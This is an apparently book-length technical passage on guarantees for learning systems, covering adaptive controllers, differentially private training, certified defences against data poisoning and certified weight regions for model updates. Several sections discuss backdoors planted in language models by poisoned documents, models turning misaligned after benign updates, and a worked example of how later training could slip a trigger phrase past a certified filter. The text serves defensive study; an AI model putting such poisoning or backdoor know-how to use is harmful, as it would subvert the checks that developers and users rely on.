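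### Bursting, and the case for rich inputs

A controller can also fail because its inputs vary too little for it to learn the plant's parameters. Consider a plant x′ = ax + bu with a = b = 1, and a controller that applies u = −2x, so that the error obeys x′ = −x. A learner that estimates a and b from this behaviour can't tell the true values from a = 3 and b = 2, or from a = −1 and b = 0, because a − 2b equals −1 in all three cases. Small amounts of noise can make its estimates drift among such pairs without making its predictions worse.

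Suppose the estimates drift close to a = −1 and b = 0. These values describe a plant that is stable without feedback, so a controller that relied on them might reduce its feedback. The real plant's output would then start to diverge. This would give the learner informative data, the estimates would improve, and the plant would settle down until the estimates drifted again. Anderson discusses this behavior, called bursting, and how to prevent it. A long record of calm operation is poor evidence that such a controller is safe, because calm operation allows the estimates to drift.

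The usual fix is persistent excitation. An input is persistently exciting if, in every time window of some fixed length, it exercises every combination of the unknown parameters by at least some minimum amount. In the example, adding a small sine wave to u would separate a from b, because u would no longer be a fixed multiple of x. But the added signal disturbs the machine for as long as it operates, and its frequencies must be suitable, because Kokotovic and colleagues found that parameters can drift even when the inputs are persistently exciting.

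### Changing the rule to stop the drift

Other remedies change the learning rule itself. The toy controller is enough to compare them, with γ = 1, a = 1, a disturbance of 0.1 and the two-stage actuator. This actuator makes the loop unstable once k exceeds 16.2.

A dead zone switches off learning when the error is small. If the threshold is 0.02, k stops rising at about 6, where the remaining error, 0.1/(k − 1), falls to 0.02. To choose the threshold, the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. With a disturbance of 0.4 and the same threshold, k would have to reach 21 before learning stopped, and the loop would become unstable before then.

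Leakage makes the learned number k decay steadily towards zero, so the rule becomes k′ = γx² − σk. With σ = 0.01, k settles at about 1.75, far below the limit. The drawback is that leakage leaves an error even when there is no disturbance. The original rule would remove the error completely in that case, but with leakage k decays until it no longer exceeds a. The error then settles at 0.1, which is just enough to stop k from decaying further.

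Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed set by cancelling any update that would take them out of it. For the toy controller, this could mean that k stops at 10. The limit holds for every history, including those with unforeseen disturbances, so it is an invariant of the rule, like the clip on the valve. The Lyapunov proof still holds, provided that some suitable k* lies inside the set. When k is at the limit, an update that raised it would move it further from k*, so cancelling that update cannot make V larger.

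However, a limit on k guarantees safe behaviour only if every permitted k is safe for the actual plant. If a is 3 instead of 1, the same actuator makes the loop unstable at a gain of about 9.8, so a limit of 10 is too high. If a is 12 and the actuator is perfect, a limit of 10 is too low to control the plant. The original proof worked for every a, but to choose a limit for k, the designer must know a range for a and something about the actuator's lag. Designers can also use projection on the weights of a neural network, but they then have to find out which weights are safe.

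### The redesigned X-15 controller

Dydek and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a new controller for their simulated X-15. It adds a learned correction to a conventional controller whose gains were calculated in advance for ten points along the planned flight path. If the size of the learned parameters exceeds a set maximum, an extra term in the learning rule pulls them back, like leakage that acts only outside a boundary. The rule also calculates how much of the error comes from control surfaces that have reached their limits, and excludes that part from learning. Otherwise the controller might keep raising its gains even though the surfaces could move no further.

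The proof treats a failure as an unknown loss of effectiveness in the control surfaces. The designer must know the form of the aircraft's equations, how far the control surfaces can move, the direction in which each one acts, and the maximum size of the parameters. The proof also approximates the equations near the planned flight path. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky give the underlying theorem in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, which keeps the aircraft's motion bounded if the commands vary sufficiently slowly. This condition is on the history of commands, and someone has to check it for each mission.

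In the simulation, the new controller flew the normal mission about as well as the MH-96. When Dydek and colleagues repeated the 80% loss of effectiveness, the new controller completed the manoeuvre with much of its usual accuracy, although the surfaces were at or near their limits for long periods. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

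That is far more than the simulation can support, since the published results cover only one flight path, with and without one failure. They also don't show how much of the improvement came from learning. The new controller measured more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96 did, accounted for how the aircraft's axes affect each other, and was built on a better conventional controller. Testing that conventional controller alone would have helped separate these effects.

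The test also left out some of what went wrong in 1967. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the crash to failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, which also affected the pilot's decisions. The new controller relies on measurements of the angles at which the aircraft meets the air. NASA described the pilot's readings of those angles as unreliable at high altitude, but only a control surface failed in the simulation.

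Proofs like this one have not satisfied the authorities that certify aircraft. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, consider many adaptive designs infeasible for high-risk aerospace systems, because the methods for analysing their stability are either intractable for complex models or impossible to reconcile with classical requirements. The redesigned X-15 controller has a stability proof, but its designers already knew which failure it would face. They included a loss of effectiveness in the equations and then tested the controller on that same failure, so its success is only weak evidence that it could handle failures the equations leave out.

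## Private training: limiting what any one record can teach

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a learning rule, and it holds for every possible data set, including one written by an attacker. The stability proofs for adaptive controllers, by contrast, cover only the machines and disturbances that their equations describe. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect people whose records contribute to published statistics, and developers now also use it to train models on sensitive data.

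The learning rule has to involve some randomness. Let M be a rule that turns a data set into a trained model, and call two data sets neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set A of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ.

Here ε limits the factor by which one record can change a probability, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Privacy is "pure" when δ is zero. With pure privacy and ε = 1, one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.72.

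A could be the set of all models that fulfil requests for malware, so this bound applies to behaviour as well as weights. But it only compares two data sets. If the model would probably have learned to write malware without the record, the guarantee allows it to learn that with the record too.

A learner that stores one number shows how the proof works. It clips every record to between −1 and 1, adds the records to get a total S, and stores S plus random noise. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, so the probability density of storing z is proportional to exp(−ε|z − S|). One extra record moves S by at most 1, so it changes the density at any z by a factor of at most e^ε. Without the clip, a single record with a value of one million would break this guarantee. The proof uses only the clip and the noise, both parts of the rule, so an auditor can check it before any data arrive.

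### DP-SGD, step by step

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) applies the same idea to neural networks. Its algorithm, DP-SGD, modifies stochastic gradient descent, the form of gradient descent that uses one small batch of records at a time. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch by including each record independently with a small probability.
2. For each record in the batch, compute the gradient g, which shows how to change the weights to fit that record.
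3. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), so that none is longer than C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the weights, and add the step's privacy cost to a running account.

If C is 1, a gradient of length 40 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.3 stays as it is. No record can move the sum by more than C, however unusual it is, and the noise is proportional to C.

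The learner has to clip each record's gradient before averaging. Suppose 99 records pull a weight to the left with gradients of length 1, and one record pulls it to the right with a gradient of length 1,000. The average points right, and clipping it doesn't change its direction, so one record has reversed the update. If the learner first clips each gradient to length 1, the average is 0.98 to the left. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), researchers deliberately made code with a claimed ε of 1.27 clip after averaging, and showed that the true ε was above 35.

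The privacy account is needed because every step reveals a little more about the data. Adding up the ε values for 10,000 steps, each with ε = 0.01, gives a total of 100, which is too large to be useful. The advanced composition theorem gives a tighter bound of about 6.3 if δ is one in a million, and the accounting method in the 2016 paper gives an even tighter one.

Each step's bound holds whatever weights the earlier steps produced, so the proof can use induction over updates. An auditor who knows the noise level, the sampling probability and the number of steps can calculate ε without seeing any records. But the number of steps has to be fixed, because ε grows as the learner keeps training on the same records.

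### What many records can teach together

To bound the effect of ten records, we can apply the definition ten times, changing one record each time. This is called group privacy. With ε = 1 and pure privacy, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so an outcome with a probability of one in a million could reach about 2%. With 14 records, the factor is about 1.2 million, so the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits that outcome's probability.

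The same arithmetic applies to a learner that starts in an audited state and then receives n records. Compared with receiving none, those records can multiply the probability of a behaviour by up to e^(nε). A one-in-a-million behaviour can therefore become nearly certain only if nε is at least about 13.8. An auditor could rule this out for a million records by requiring ε to be below 0.0000138. But the bound, like a cap on VC dimension, applies to useful and harmful behaviours alike, so the learner also could not reliably acquire any useful behaviour that was equally unlikely at the start.

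Attackers can often supply more than one record. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They needed nearly the same number of malicious documents for each model size, although the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. These experiments did not test private training, but they suggest that a defence has to withstand the combined effect of multiple records.

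### A vote among models trained on separate data

Certified defences against data poisoning are designed for such groups, and prove that up to a certain number of corrupted records cannot change a particular answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and lets the models vote. Each record's part is computed from its own contents alone, so adding a record doesn't move the others. If training is also deterministic, inserting or deleting one record changes only one model, and so at most one vote.

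Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. After 19 insertions or deletions, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, so the answer doesn't change. A twentieth change could produce a tie. Altering a record can count as two changes, because the altered version may belong to a different part. The answer is therefore guaranteed to stay the same for only up to nine arbitrary alterations, or up to 19 if the altered records can't change parts. This is the case, for example, when an attacker can change only the labels and records are assigned to parts without using labels.

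This guarantee needs no noise and makes no assumption about the other records, but its strength depends on the margin of each vote, which nobody knows until the models have been trained. One record could change the result of a 51 to 49 vote. The certificate also covers wrong answers, since most of the models may have learned the wrong answer from uncorrupted data.

On MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, at least half of the test answers could withstand more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, at least half could withstand nine.

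### Bounding the training run

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) bounds the training of a single model by keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each step, the method calculates the range of updates that any weights within those limits could produce, allows for the worst effect of a given number of corrupted records, and adjusts the limits. At the end, the limits enclose every set of weights that this much corruption could have produced. If every set of weights within the limits gives the same answer to a question, the corruption cannot change that answer.

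The researchers tried this on a network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. They retrained its last layer with batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed a disease that was new to the network. An attacker would have to mislabel at least 600 images per batch before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before retraining. On MNIST, the method computed its guarantees against false labels in seconds. Levine and Feizi's approach, in which models vote, took about 20 hours to train 3,000 models but gave stronger guarantees in every case.

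The fast method's limits can be very loose. In a small example with 128 records and ten weights, the researchers allowed one false label. The widths of the limits added up to 339.7 with the fast method, which took 2.2 seconds, and to 15.3 with an exact calculation over the whole run, which took 54 minutes. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove the remaining looseness by also including the final test in the exact calculation, but only for small linear models.

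Both methods start from an actual data set, with a fixed order and fixed initial weights, and analyze what would happen if some records were different. An auditor therefore cannot use them before deployment to bound what a learner will acquire from unknown data. Designers can instead choose a safe region of weights first and keep every update inside it. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) comes closer to the situation after deployment, with bounds on the harm from an attacker who adapts as the learner trains.

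### The cost for a language model

VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model that Google released in 2025, was at that time the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. In September 2026, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues still used it to study private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, so one sequence can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from δ. A long document may fill several sequences, and some documents appeared up to seven times in the training data, where each copy counts separately. For seven sequences the factor is e^14, or about 1.2 million, so even an outcome with a probability of one in a million has no useful bound.

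The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training data and methods. The researchers found no memorisation when they gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They did find memorisation in every non-private Gemma model.

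Ramesh and colleagues had the models write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims. On scientific topics, an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated the articles used to check the claims.

They also trained the original small GPT-2 on invented facts, for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At the strictest settings, with ε at 13 and 6, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The group bound for so many records would have allowed the model to learn every fact perfectly, so the noise blocked far more than the theorem guarantees. But the blocked facts were harmless, so an auditor might find this only partly encouraging. The data set was also small, and with more data the same ε usually requires less noise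 relative to what the records have in common.

### Private learning from a stream

Privacy is harder to guarantee when a model keeps learning after release. One person's data can affect every later output, and people may choose their next inputs in response to earlier outputs, as *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) explains.

Theorists have partly worked out how much privacy impairs learning for simple classifiers. Suppose the correct rule answers "yes" to exactly one unknown input and "no" to all others. The learner sees a stream of inputs, guesses each answer and then learns whether it was right. Without privacy, it can answer "no" until it makes a mistake, which identifies the special input. It therefore makes at most one mistake, however long the stream.

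More generally, the smallest limit on mistakes that a learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of its class of rules, as *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes. In its definition, an adversary asks questions one at a time, choosing each after seeing the correct answer to the last. The dimension is the largest number of questions for which every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. For the class of rules with a single "yes", the dimension is 1.

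A private learner can't use the simple strategy, because one record would completely change its later answers. It sometimes has to guess "yes" without good evidence, which leads to mistakes. *Lower Bounds for Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation and Online Threshold Queries* (2024) proves that, over a stream of length T, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to log T. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) shows that, if the stream doesn't depend on the learner's answers, some private learners make a number of mistakes that grows no faster than a polynomial in log T and the Littlestone dimension.

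In October 2026, *Private online learning and prediction for Littlestone classes* showed that mistakes must also grow with the length of the stream for every class with a finite Littlestone dimension of at least two, even with a much larger δ. No fixed limit on mistakes can therefore hold for a stream that never ends. The growth can be logarithmic, though, and the logarithm of a billion is only three times that of a thousand.

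People who use a deployed assistant come back and supply more records, so it also matters whether a privacy guarantee protects a single record or all of a user's records. *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (2026) gives a guarantee for a model that learns a series of tasks, but each protected record must belong to only one task. The guarantee does not directly cover a user who contributes records to several tasks.

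### Audits that found the guarantee broken

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm, but the code may not implement that algorithm correctly. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a training program with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. The error on that image fell below a chosen threshold for 174 models in the first group and 4,922 in the second. After allowing for chance, these counts implied an ε of at least 2.79. The program had divided by the batch size one time too many when calculating the noise, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096.

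Looking inside the program can take less work. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, ran code on neighbouring data sets with the same random outputs and compared the intermediate values. They examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. One program removed extreme values from the data but then computed its statistics from the original data. Opacus, a library for DP-SGD, used the exact number of records, which was supposed to be private, to set the expected batch size. This flaw matters mainly for small data sets.

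Another error comes from how programs choose their batches. The usual calculation of ε assumes that each record enters each batch independently, but many developers shuffle the data and work through it in order because this is more efficient. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Scalable DP-SGD* that shuffling can give a much weaker guarantee than developers report. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured leakage of up to four times the claimed value. Many large-scale implementations still shuffle, according to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). VaultGemma's developers instead drew batches at random and padded or trimmed them to a fixed size.

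A statistical test like the one Tramèr and colleagues ran can disprove a privacy claim but cannot confirm it, because the guarantee covers every possible record. They tried only 25 candidate images before choosing the one that exposed the error.

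## Keeping updated weights inside a certified region

Methods that bound a training run against poisoning can allow for any number of corrupted records. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) includes the extreme case, in which every record may differ. If the random choices stay fixed, the calculated region then contains every model that training could produce from a data set of the same size, but it might include many bad models.

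The alternative is to confine the learner to a region that contains only acceptable models. Engineers do this when they project an adaptive controller's gains onto a fixed set, but a controller may have only a few gains. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate such regions for neural networks.

Testing the model before each update is a poor substitute. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that some language models pass all the standard tests of their outputs and then become severely misaligned after one benign update. Testing again after every update takes time and may require data that the developer no longer has. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines, which let medical device manufacturers plan model updates in advance if they can show that the updates will be safe.

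### A guarantee for every future data set

Let θ be the model's current weights. An update mechanism M takes θ and a new data set D′ and proposes a change to the weights. The function φ scores the model on one example, with lower scores being better. It could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. M is δ-safe if, for every D′,

E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ,

where the average is over examples (x, y) from the task that the model has already learned. If δ is 0.1, the updated model must still be right on at least 90% of the old task, whatever D′ contains.

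An attacker may choose the new data D′, so the definition cannot require the model to do well on it. D′ may also be empty, so the original model must already meet the standard. A mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe whenever the original model meets that standard.

To find less trivial mechanisms, the researchers define a locally invariant domain as a connected region T of weight settings that contains θ and in which every setting has an average score of at most δ. Any learning rule becomes δ-safe if it ends each update by projecting the weights onto T, which means moving them to the nearest point of T. If T is a box, with lower and upper limits for each weight, projection clips each weight to its limits, like the clip on the valve. The proof holds however the learner arrived at its proposal, so it covers gradient descent, reinforcement learning and even random changes.

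The experiments clip the weights throughout training, so that each step starts from a permitted model. Clipping only once, at the end, might produce a model that performs badly on both tasks.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the publisher of an open model could use such a region to guarantee that other people's fine-tuning preserves its alignment. The guarantee would hold only if those people applied the projection. Anyone who has the weights can skip it, just as an agent with access to its own gate could disable it.

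### Bounding every model in a box

A box contains infinitely many models, so nobody can test them one by one. Interval bound propagation covers them all by replacing each number in the network's calculation with a range. If a weight is in [0.9, 1.1] and its input is 2, their product is in [1.8, 2.2]. The sum of two ranges runs from the sum of their lower ends to the sum of their upper ends. Most activation functions never decrease, so applying one to both ends of a range gives the new range. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every output.

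Suppose a classifier computes the scores 2w₁ and 2w₂ for some input and chooses the class with the higher score. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.6, the scores are 2 and 1.2, so it chooses the first class. If each weight may move by up to 0.1, the first score is at least 1.8 and the second is at most 1.4, so every model within these limits still chooses the first class. If each weight may move by up to 0.2, both scores can be 1.6, so that choice is no longer guaranteed for this input.

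The method does this for each test example and counts the examples that every model in the box gets right. Their share of the test set is the certified accuracy, and no model in the box can score lower on that test set. The worst model's actual accuracy may be higher, because the weights that are worst for one example may be fine for another. The calculation takes at most four times as long as running the network normally.

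Intervals can also be too wide because interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two units pass on the same product, which lies in [1.8, 2.2], and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 0.4]. In a deep network, these overestimates accumulate from layer to layer. They do not arise in a single linear layer with a fixed input, because each weight appears only once.

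This makes early layers hard to certify, since every later layer can widen the ranges they produce. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in deep enough networks, the early layers' weights will hardly be able to change and only the last layers will be able to learn.

### Finding a box with room to learn

A box that contains only the original weights is always valid, but it allows no learning. The researchers therefore search for the largest box that meets the specification by training the box's limits. The search widens the box, while a penalty that grows when the certified score is too poor narrows it. Accuracy gives no useful gradient because an answer switches abruptly from right to wrong, so the search uses the probability of the correct answer instead. The researchers then compute the final certificate with the actual accuracy.

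The largest box is not necessarily the best one for learning. In one search, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that gave the best results on the next task had appeared early. The later growth seemed to be mainly in weights that had little effect on the output. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search. When new data arrive, it can use the box closest to the proposed weights or the one with the lowest error on the current batch.

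Each new task can shrink the range allowed for a weight but never widen it. Suppose the first task's box allows a weight to be anywhere in [0.9, 1.1]. After the learner trains on the second task, the weight is 1.08, and the second task's box allows [1.0, 1.2]. To protect both tasks, the weight must stay in the overlap, [1.0, 1.1]. A developer who has kept some of the old data can calculate a new box around the current weights, which may widen the range again.

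*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) describes an earlier method of this kind, InterContiNet, which starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until the network is accurate enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say its intervals tend to collapse, leaving little room for later tasks. On two small image tasks, InterContiNet took 70 seconds, compared with 43 for their method and 16 for ordinary training.

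### The margin for a finite test

The definition concerns the average over all examples of the old task, but a developer has only a sample. If the score is between 0 and 1 and the test has N independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives the necessary margin. With probability at least 1 − β, the true average exceeds the average on the sample by no more than

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

For 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. So to guarantee 90% accuracy, the box must have a certified accuracy of about 91.5% on those examples.

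A single margin covers all the models in the box, because the test measures whether every model in it gets each example right. But the inequality applies only if the developer chose the box before looking at the test examples. A search that used those examples would widen the box wherever they allowed it, and the certificate would overstate the box's accuracy. In the extreme case, a search that used one test image could find a huge box whose models all get that image right but almost never all get another image right.

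The developer should therefore choose the box with one set of examples and certify it with another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for a test set held out from training, but their published algorithm uses the same data to train the model and find its box. Saving several boxes also increases the margin, because the guarantee must hold for whichever one the learner later uses. For ten boxes, the margin with 10,000 examples rises from 1.5 to 1.9 points.

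Small test sets need much larger margins. The standard MNIST test set has about 2,000 images for any pair of digits, which gives a margin of 3.4 points for a single box.

### Experiments with images and text

In the Split-MNIST experiment, a small network learned the ten handwritten digits in five pairs, one after another. It had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, all trainable. The researchers compared their method with ordinary training and with several methods that try to prevent forgetting. One of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises but does not forbid changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.

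When the researchers told the network which pair each image came from, all the methods designed to prevent forgetting did well. When the network had to choose among all the digits seen so far, accuracy fell as the number of tasks grew. The certified method remained competitive here and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. That minimum was below the measured accuracy, as expected of a worst-case bound.

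A separate test shows how much the box can restrict learning. After learning one pair of digits, the network learned a second pair inside the box, again without being told which pair an image came from. On average, it classified only 20% of images from the second pair correctly. Freezing a carefully chosen 5% of the weights while searching for the box raised this to 39%. Accuracy rose to 73% when the search used some data from the second task in advance to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze. Results for both improved versions varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of at least 15 percentage points.

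So the box prevented forgetting partly by preventing learning, unless the designers knew something about what would come next. A wrong guess about the future would leave room for the wrong weight changes, but it would not invalidate the certificate, because the guess affects only the shape of the box.

For Split-CIFAR, the network learned to classify photographed objects, one pair of classes at a time. The researchers trained all of a ResNet18, a standard image network, on the first pair and then updated only its final classifier. When the network only had to tell animals from other objects, the certified method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, although the accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the alternatives actually achieved. Every method performed poorly when the network had to name the class from all those seen so far.

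The text experiments left even more of the network frozen. The researchers used five language models from different companies to turn online comments into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They trained a linear layer on the embeddings to recognise hate speech, certified a box around that layer, and updated the layer on each of five other collections of comments. Every model kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original collection, and its measured accuracy was higher than the guarantee. Accuracy on the new collections was sometimes slightly lower than with an unconstrained alternative and sometimes equal or higher.

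The results were similar when the researchers trained a layer to judge the sentiment of English text and then updated it on other languages. Several models did about as well on the new languages as a comparison model trained with EWC and kept a useful guarantee for English.

The paper's language-model experiments updated only a linear layer and left the language models unchanged. That layer had at most a few thousand weights, and interval bounds are exact for a single linear layer with fixed inputs. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how far the billions of weights that produced the embeddings could move within a certified box.

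Some researchers have tried to protect a whole language model by locating the weights responsible for its safe behaviour and restricting changes to them. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examines four methods for finding such weights. The regions these methods identified varied greatly with the data set used for the search, and their overlaps did not converge on a consistent set of weights. Without a certificate, there was little reason to think that restricting changes to any one of these regions would keep the model safe.

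### Old data and new behaviour

A certified box limits what the model can forget about the old task, but it may not limit what the model learns to do with other inputs.

Suppose a filter blocks a message when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. The first input, x₁, measures how suspicious the message looks, and x₂ is 1 if the message contains a certain phrase and 0 otherwise. If the phrase never occurs in the old data, w₂ has no effect there, so a box can let w₂ take any value without lowering the certified accuracy. Later training could then create a backdoor by making w₂ so negative that the filter lets through every message containing the phrase, and the certificate would still be correct.

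Searching for the largest box makes this more likely, because the search can freely widen the limits on weights that the old data do not test. A new task can use those same weights without disturbing the old one, which makes the box useful both for learning and to an attacker.

Developers could add prohibited behaviour to the specification. For example, they could collect requests for malware and require the model to refuse 99% of them. But the certificate, like a cap on capacity, would limit only the average error on requests from the same source, so the model could still comply when someone asks for malware in a new way.

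Interval arithmetic can also handle ranges of inputs. If the filter's specification covered every x₂ between 0 and 1, the box would have to limit w₂, whether or not the phrase occurred in the data. But input ranges would loosen the bounds, and someone would have to specify the right answer for every input in the range. Specifying those answers is easy for a filter with two inputs and much harder for photographs or conversations.

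### SafeAdapt, where the list of situations is complete

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses certified boxes for reinforcement learning in worlds small enough for designers to list every dangerous situation. In Frozen Lake, one of its two test environments, an agent crosses a grid and must avoid holes in the ice. The designers supply a function that labels an action in a given state as unsafe if it could lead straight into a hole. They then list every state with at least one unsafe action, along with its safe actions.

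The agent's network assigns a probability to each action, and the deployed agent takes the most probable one. To guarantee that this action is safe, SafeAdapt requires the total probability of the safe actions to exceed M/(1 + M), where M is the number of safe actions in the state. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. At least one of them must then have a probability above 1/3, and all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe.

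The threshold is stricter than necessary. An agent with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the safe actions and 0.40 for the unsafe one would choose a safe action but fail the test. However, increasing the safe total would not be enough to keep the choice safe. If the probabilities changed to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total would rise from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent would now choose the unsafe action.

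SafeAdapt uses interval bounds to find a box of weights in which the condition holds for every state on the list. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a Rashomon set. The agent then trains on a new task, and the method clips the agent's weights to the box after each step. Because the list contains every dangerous state of the old task, the guarantee needs no margin for sampling error.

The table gives averages over ten runs after the agents adapted to a new task. In Poisoned Apple, the other environment, an agent collects apples and must avoid the poisoned ones.

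| Environment and method | Dangerous states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unconstrained | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unconstrained | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
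| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, too, a few bad choices were enough to make most episodes unsafe. The unconstrained agent chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states, yet only one episode in ten was safe, so an average over states could have made the agent look safer than it was. SafeAdapt avoided this problem by requiring a safe choice in every state, and this restriction did not reduce the reward on these new tasks. On a larger, eight-by-eight lake, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the other methods on the new task.

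The theorem covers only the old task. The new lake has holes in other places, and the agent could still learn to walk into them. If the designers knew where those holes were, they could add them to the list before calculating the box. So a certified region can exclude behaviour the agent has not yet learned, if the designers can describe the behaviour and every situation in which it would be wrong. The proof also requires a finite number of states, correct labels and an agent that always takes its most probable action.

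### Updates hidden in rounding gaps

Some boxes are much easier to compute because they are not based on behaviour. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes its boxes from how developers compress language models. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, plus a scale for each block of weights, so many values round to the same code. For example, if the neighbouring levels are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, every value between 0.5 and 0.7 rounds to 0.6. The researchers call this interval a cell.

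An update may move each weight only within its cell, so rounding the updated weights gives back exactly the file that the developer released. To be safe, the method leaves an unused margin of 1% of the cell's width at each end, so the weight in the example may range from 0.502 to 0.698. Each updated weight has the form

w = ŵ + M · tanh(z),

where ŵ is the released value, M is the distance to the nearer end of the permitted range, and z comes from the trained numbers. Since tanh is always between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push the weight out of its cell. This containment is an invariant of the learning rule, and it holds for any data.

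Liu and colleagues checked whether updated weights stayed in their cells by rounding each one and comparing its code with the released code. In their largest test, on a model with 27 billion parameters, all 24 billion weights that the method constrained still rounded to their released codes. The check is needed because computers store numbers with limited precision, which can push a weight out of its cell. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter model, 37,443 weights left their cells when stored in 16 bits, and none did when stored in 32 bits. Those cells were so narrow that the rounding error exceeded the margin. Freezing the weights in blocks with such narrow cells, about 272,000 out of 6.9 billion weights, solved the problem. In two long series of updates to a smaller model, a single weight still escaped.

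The cells have room for a lot of new knowledge. One 1.7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1.6% of 507 questions about recent drugs, lottery draws and other facts before an update and 95.7% afterwards. It recalled all 99 lottery draws exactly. But each further update leaves less room. When the model learned four tasks of invented facts in sequence, it learned 51% of the facts in the first task but only 30% in the last.

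But keeping the weights inside their cells does not keep the model working. Liu and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with too high a learning rate raised its perplexity on passages from novels from 24 to about 7,100. The researchers then moved every weight to the nearest point in its cell. Rounding the weights would then have returned the released file, but the perplexity had risen to 2.1 million.

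Random sampling would not have revealed this danger. When the researchers filled the cells of a 4-billion-parameter model with random values, its perplexity on the same kind of text rose by only about 6%. Most of the box may therefore be harmless, but a learner does not move at random. The researchers also could not calculate a limit on the damage from the width of the cells. Their estimate of how much the outputs would change was too low by a factor of 16 to 383, depending on how much of each cell the random values filled.

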